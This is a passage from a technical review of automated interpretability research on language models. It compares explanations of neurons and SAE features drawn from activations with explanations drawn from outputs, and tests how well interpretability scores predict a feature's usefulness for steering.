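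On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons were active. A neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". These explanations were for the best-scoring 0.6% of all neurons. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the scores and these results to the same weakness as in the "stop" example, which is that random texts rarely reveal when an explanation is too broad.

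To test a neuron's effects, the researchers transplanted its activation from one prompt to another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They replaced the neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. Other tasks involved converting miles, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

For each task, the researchers replaced between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons, choosing them at random, by GPT-4's explanations, or by a ranking of how closely each neuron's measured activity tracked the relevant words. Replacing neurons chosen by explanation changed the answers about as often as replacing random ones. Only explanations about numbers worked better than random choice, and they still did far worse than the activity ranking. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking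 accounted for 80% of the effect.

Activity was a good guide to effects in this model, at least for large groups of neurons, but the explanations described activity too poorly to be useful. The activity ranking had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect account of one neuron's activity might reveal little about the output. Their error rates apply to an old model and an early explainer, but later researchers also tested activity and effects separately.

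### Explanations drawn from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war. A good account of the feature needs both facts, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

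The researchers use two methods to explain a feature from its outputs. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The explainer then reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't account for how later layers change the feature's contribution, and it works worse in early layers. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short texts with the feature held at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most.

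Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these explanations with ordinary ones, written from activating texts. In their activity test, a language model used the explanation to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the explanation passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the effect test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written with the feature strengthened and two with randomly chosen other features strengthened instead, and had to pick the set that matched the explanation. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The next table gives the pass rates for one group of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of just under 3 percentage points.

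| Source of the explanation | Activity test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| One explanation from all the evidence | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three explanations joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Explanations based on outputs were much worse at predicting activity and only slightly better at describing effects here. Their advantage on effects was larger for one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, where VocabProj passed 56.5% of the time and ordinary explanations passed 49.2%. For one group in GPT-2, all three single methods passed 43% to 44% of the time. Combining evidence from inputs and outputs helped more consistently.

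Output explanations can also cover features that other scores leave out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, and built prompts from the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but only 9% of those in the neuron layers. Most of the activated features needed just one ordinary token after the start-of-text marker. This shows that they can be active, though a response to a single token may have no clear meaning.

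Six graduate students rated explanations of 100 features. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic tests, but they rated VocabProj's account of effects lower than expected. The researchers suspect that readers struggle to notice subtle changes across several texts. In a separate check with three students, the language-model judge matched explanations to altered texts better than the students did. A high score on the effect test may therefore depend on differences that a human reader would miss.

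### An agent that describes both ends

Explanations from DAFI, the software agent built by Liu and colleagues, get separate scores for their description of the input, the output and the connection between them. Two researchers largely agreed with the connection scores, which range from 1 to 5.

To test the input side of an explanation, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. For the "don't stop" feature, "the bus stop" would be a good near miss. The score uses the formula from *Beyond Token Scale* to combine the share of the first group that activates the feature with the share of near misses that doesn't, so an explanation that is much too broad can't score well.

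For the output, a judge marks the tokens that the explanation covers. The score is the share of the increase in promoted tokens that the explanation captures, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that it wrongly includes. An explanation that captures 80% of the increase, with a penalty of 0.2, scores 0.6.

The agent then revises whichever part failed, for up to ten rounds. It can place every token in the vocabulary into a short template to see which ones activate the feature, or strengthen the feature in different contexts and see what changes. On 100 features, its output explanations scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The comparison favours the agent, because it sees this score and keeps its best round, while TokenChange writes a single explanation. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored DAFI's output explanations for a larger set of features, it agreed with 87% of the original judge's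 pass decisions, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. The agent still has the advantage of revising towards the score.

Liu and colleagues then compared the inputs and outputs of 215 features for which both explanations had passed. In 29.3% of them, the input and output expressed the same concept. For example, one feature was active on construction materials and promoted words like "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the concepts were different but connected, as with a feature that was active on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In the remaining 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of these features was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

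An explanation of the input would therefore miss something about the output for 70.7% of these features, but often not very much. In another of the connected pairs, the input is trucks and the output is "freight" and "loading", which many readers would have guessed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the explanations of 100 features by hand and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and only 13% had no clear relation. Both studies excluded features that lacked a good explanation of either the input or the output, so neither can show how often the two differ among all features.

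### Ninety autoencoders ranked twice

If explanations of a feature's activity often miss some of its effects, interpretability scores may be poor at identifying SAEs that are useful for steering (strengthening a feature to change what the model writes). Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2025 on 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity in each of three language models, and used the SAEBench score to measure interpretability.

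To measure steering, they took 100 features from each SAE and added each feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ten instructions. They used five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and the other five to compute the result. A judge gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The averages for the three models were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so most features hardly steered the model.

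The final version by Wang and colleagues gives a Kendall's tau of 0.298 between the two rankings of the SAEs. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ninety SAEs form 4,005 pairs. Ignoring ties, the share ranked alike is

(1 + 0.298) / 2 = 0.65

Someone who chose between two of these SAEs by interpretability score would pick the one that steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure is 58% to 71%.

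Even this weak link may partly reflect sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with about 50 features active at each token, tau was 0.54, but with about 520 active it was −0.22. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Because the interval includes zero, the interpretability score may not predict steering at all among SAEs of equal sparsity.

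### Whether the choice of features explains the gap

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from testing features that can't steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes one such feature, which is strongly active on "primary" but does not steer the model towards anything meaningful. At high strength, the model just repeats "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". The paper therefore recommends choosing features by an output score, which measures how far strengthening a feature promotes its associated tokens.

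Wang and colleagues instead strengthen a feature and measure the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the change is −0.59. They keep features with large changes in either direction, whatever the features mean. This raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. In a direct comparison, their criterion did 13% to 41% better, depending on the model.

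After selection, tau between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. If unsuitable features had been hiding a strong link, removing them should have made it clearer. Feature choice helps explain why SAEs steer badly on average, but selecting better features did not make the interpretability score a better guide to steering.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the features that matter for control. Their comparison can't quite establish that, because they calculated the new steering score only from the selected features but still used the interpretability score from the original sample. They would have to compare the two scores feature by feature within the selected group to find out whether more interpretable features steer better there.

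### Understanding a feature without controlling it

A weak link between interpretability scores and steering would be a failure of the scores only if understanding a feature's activity should enable someone to steer with it. The "primary" feature shows why it need not. A person told that the feature responds to "primary" could predict its activity well, and a high score would be correct. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) provides another example. AI agents submitted features whose activity was correlated with Portuguese text. Steering with the feature that three agents found switched the model's answers into Portuguese, but steering with the features from four others had no such effect on any of six prompts.

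The steering test also depends on the explanation of when a feature is active, because the judge in Wang and colleagues' study looked for the concept in that explanation. If a feature for "progress" reliably made the model use British spellings, it could get zero for the concept, and therefore zero overall. The test partly measures whether a feature's effect on the output matches what activates it, and Liu and colleagues found that the two often don't match.

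Steering with one feature may also fail because an SAE can split a concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Its analysis suggests that adding related, split features helps. A person could therefore understand each of these features and still get little effect from strengthening only one.

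How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants an alert when a model processes a harmful request only needs to know when a feature is active, not how it affects the next word. But switching the feature off to prevent harmful answers requires knowing its effects, which a score for activity doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They still expect explanations to be valuable for tasks such as filtering data, and object only to choosing SAEs by the interpretability score alone.

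Explanations that cover a feature's effects seem to help with steering. Liu and colleagues had a language model read DAFI's explanations and scores for 500 features and decide which features were likely to steer well. Averaged over different numbers of retained features, this selection did 23% better than no selection and 31% better than selecting by output score. By these figures, the output score did slightly worse than no selection. It had raised steering scores by 70% to 80% in Wang and colleagues' study, so the ranking of selection methods evidently depends on the setup.

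The "reputation" feature is a stronger objection to activity scores than their weak link to steering. A person who saw a few of the altered continuations would probably understand the feature at once, yet its detection score was close to chance. The score may be too low because it tests when the feature activates rather than how it changes the output. Nobody has counted how many features are like this, and the slight negative correlation Paulo and colleagues found in one layer is too weak to suggest that most low-scoring features are.
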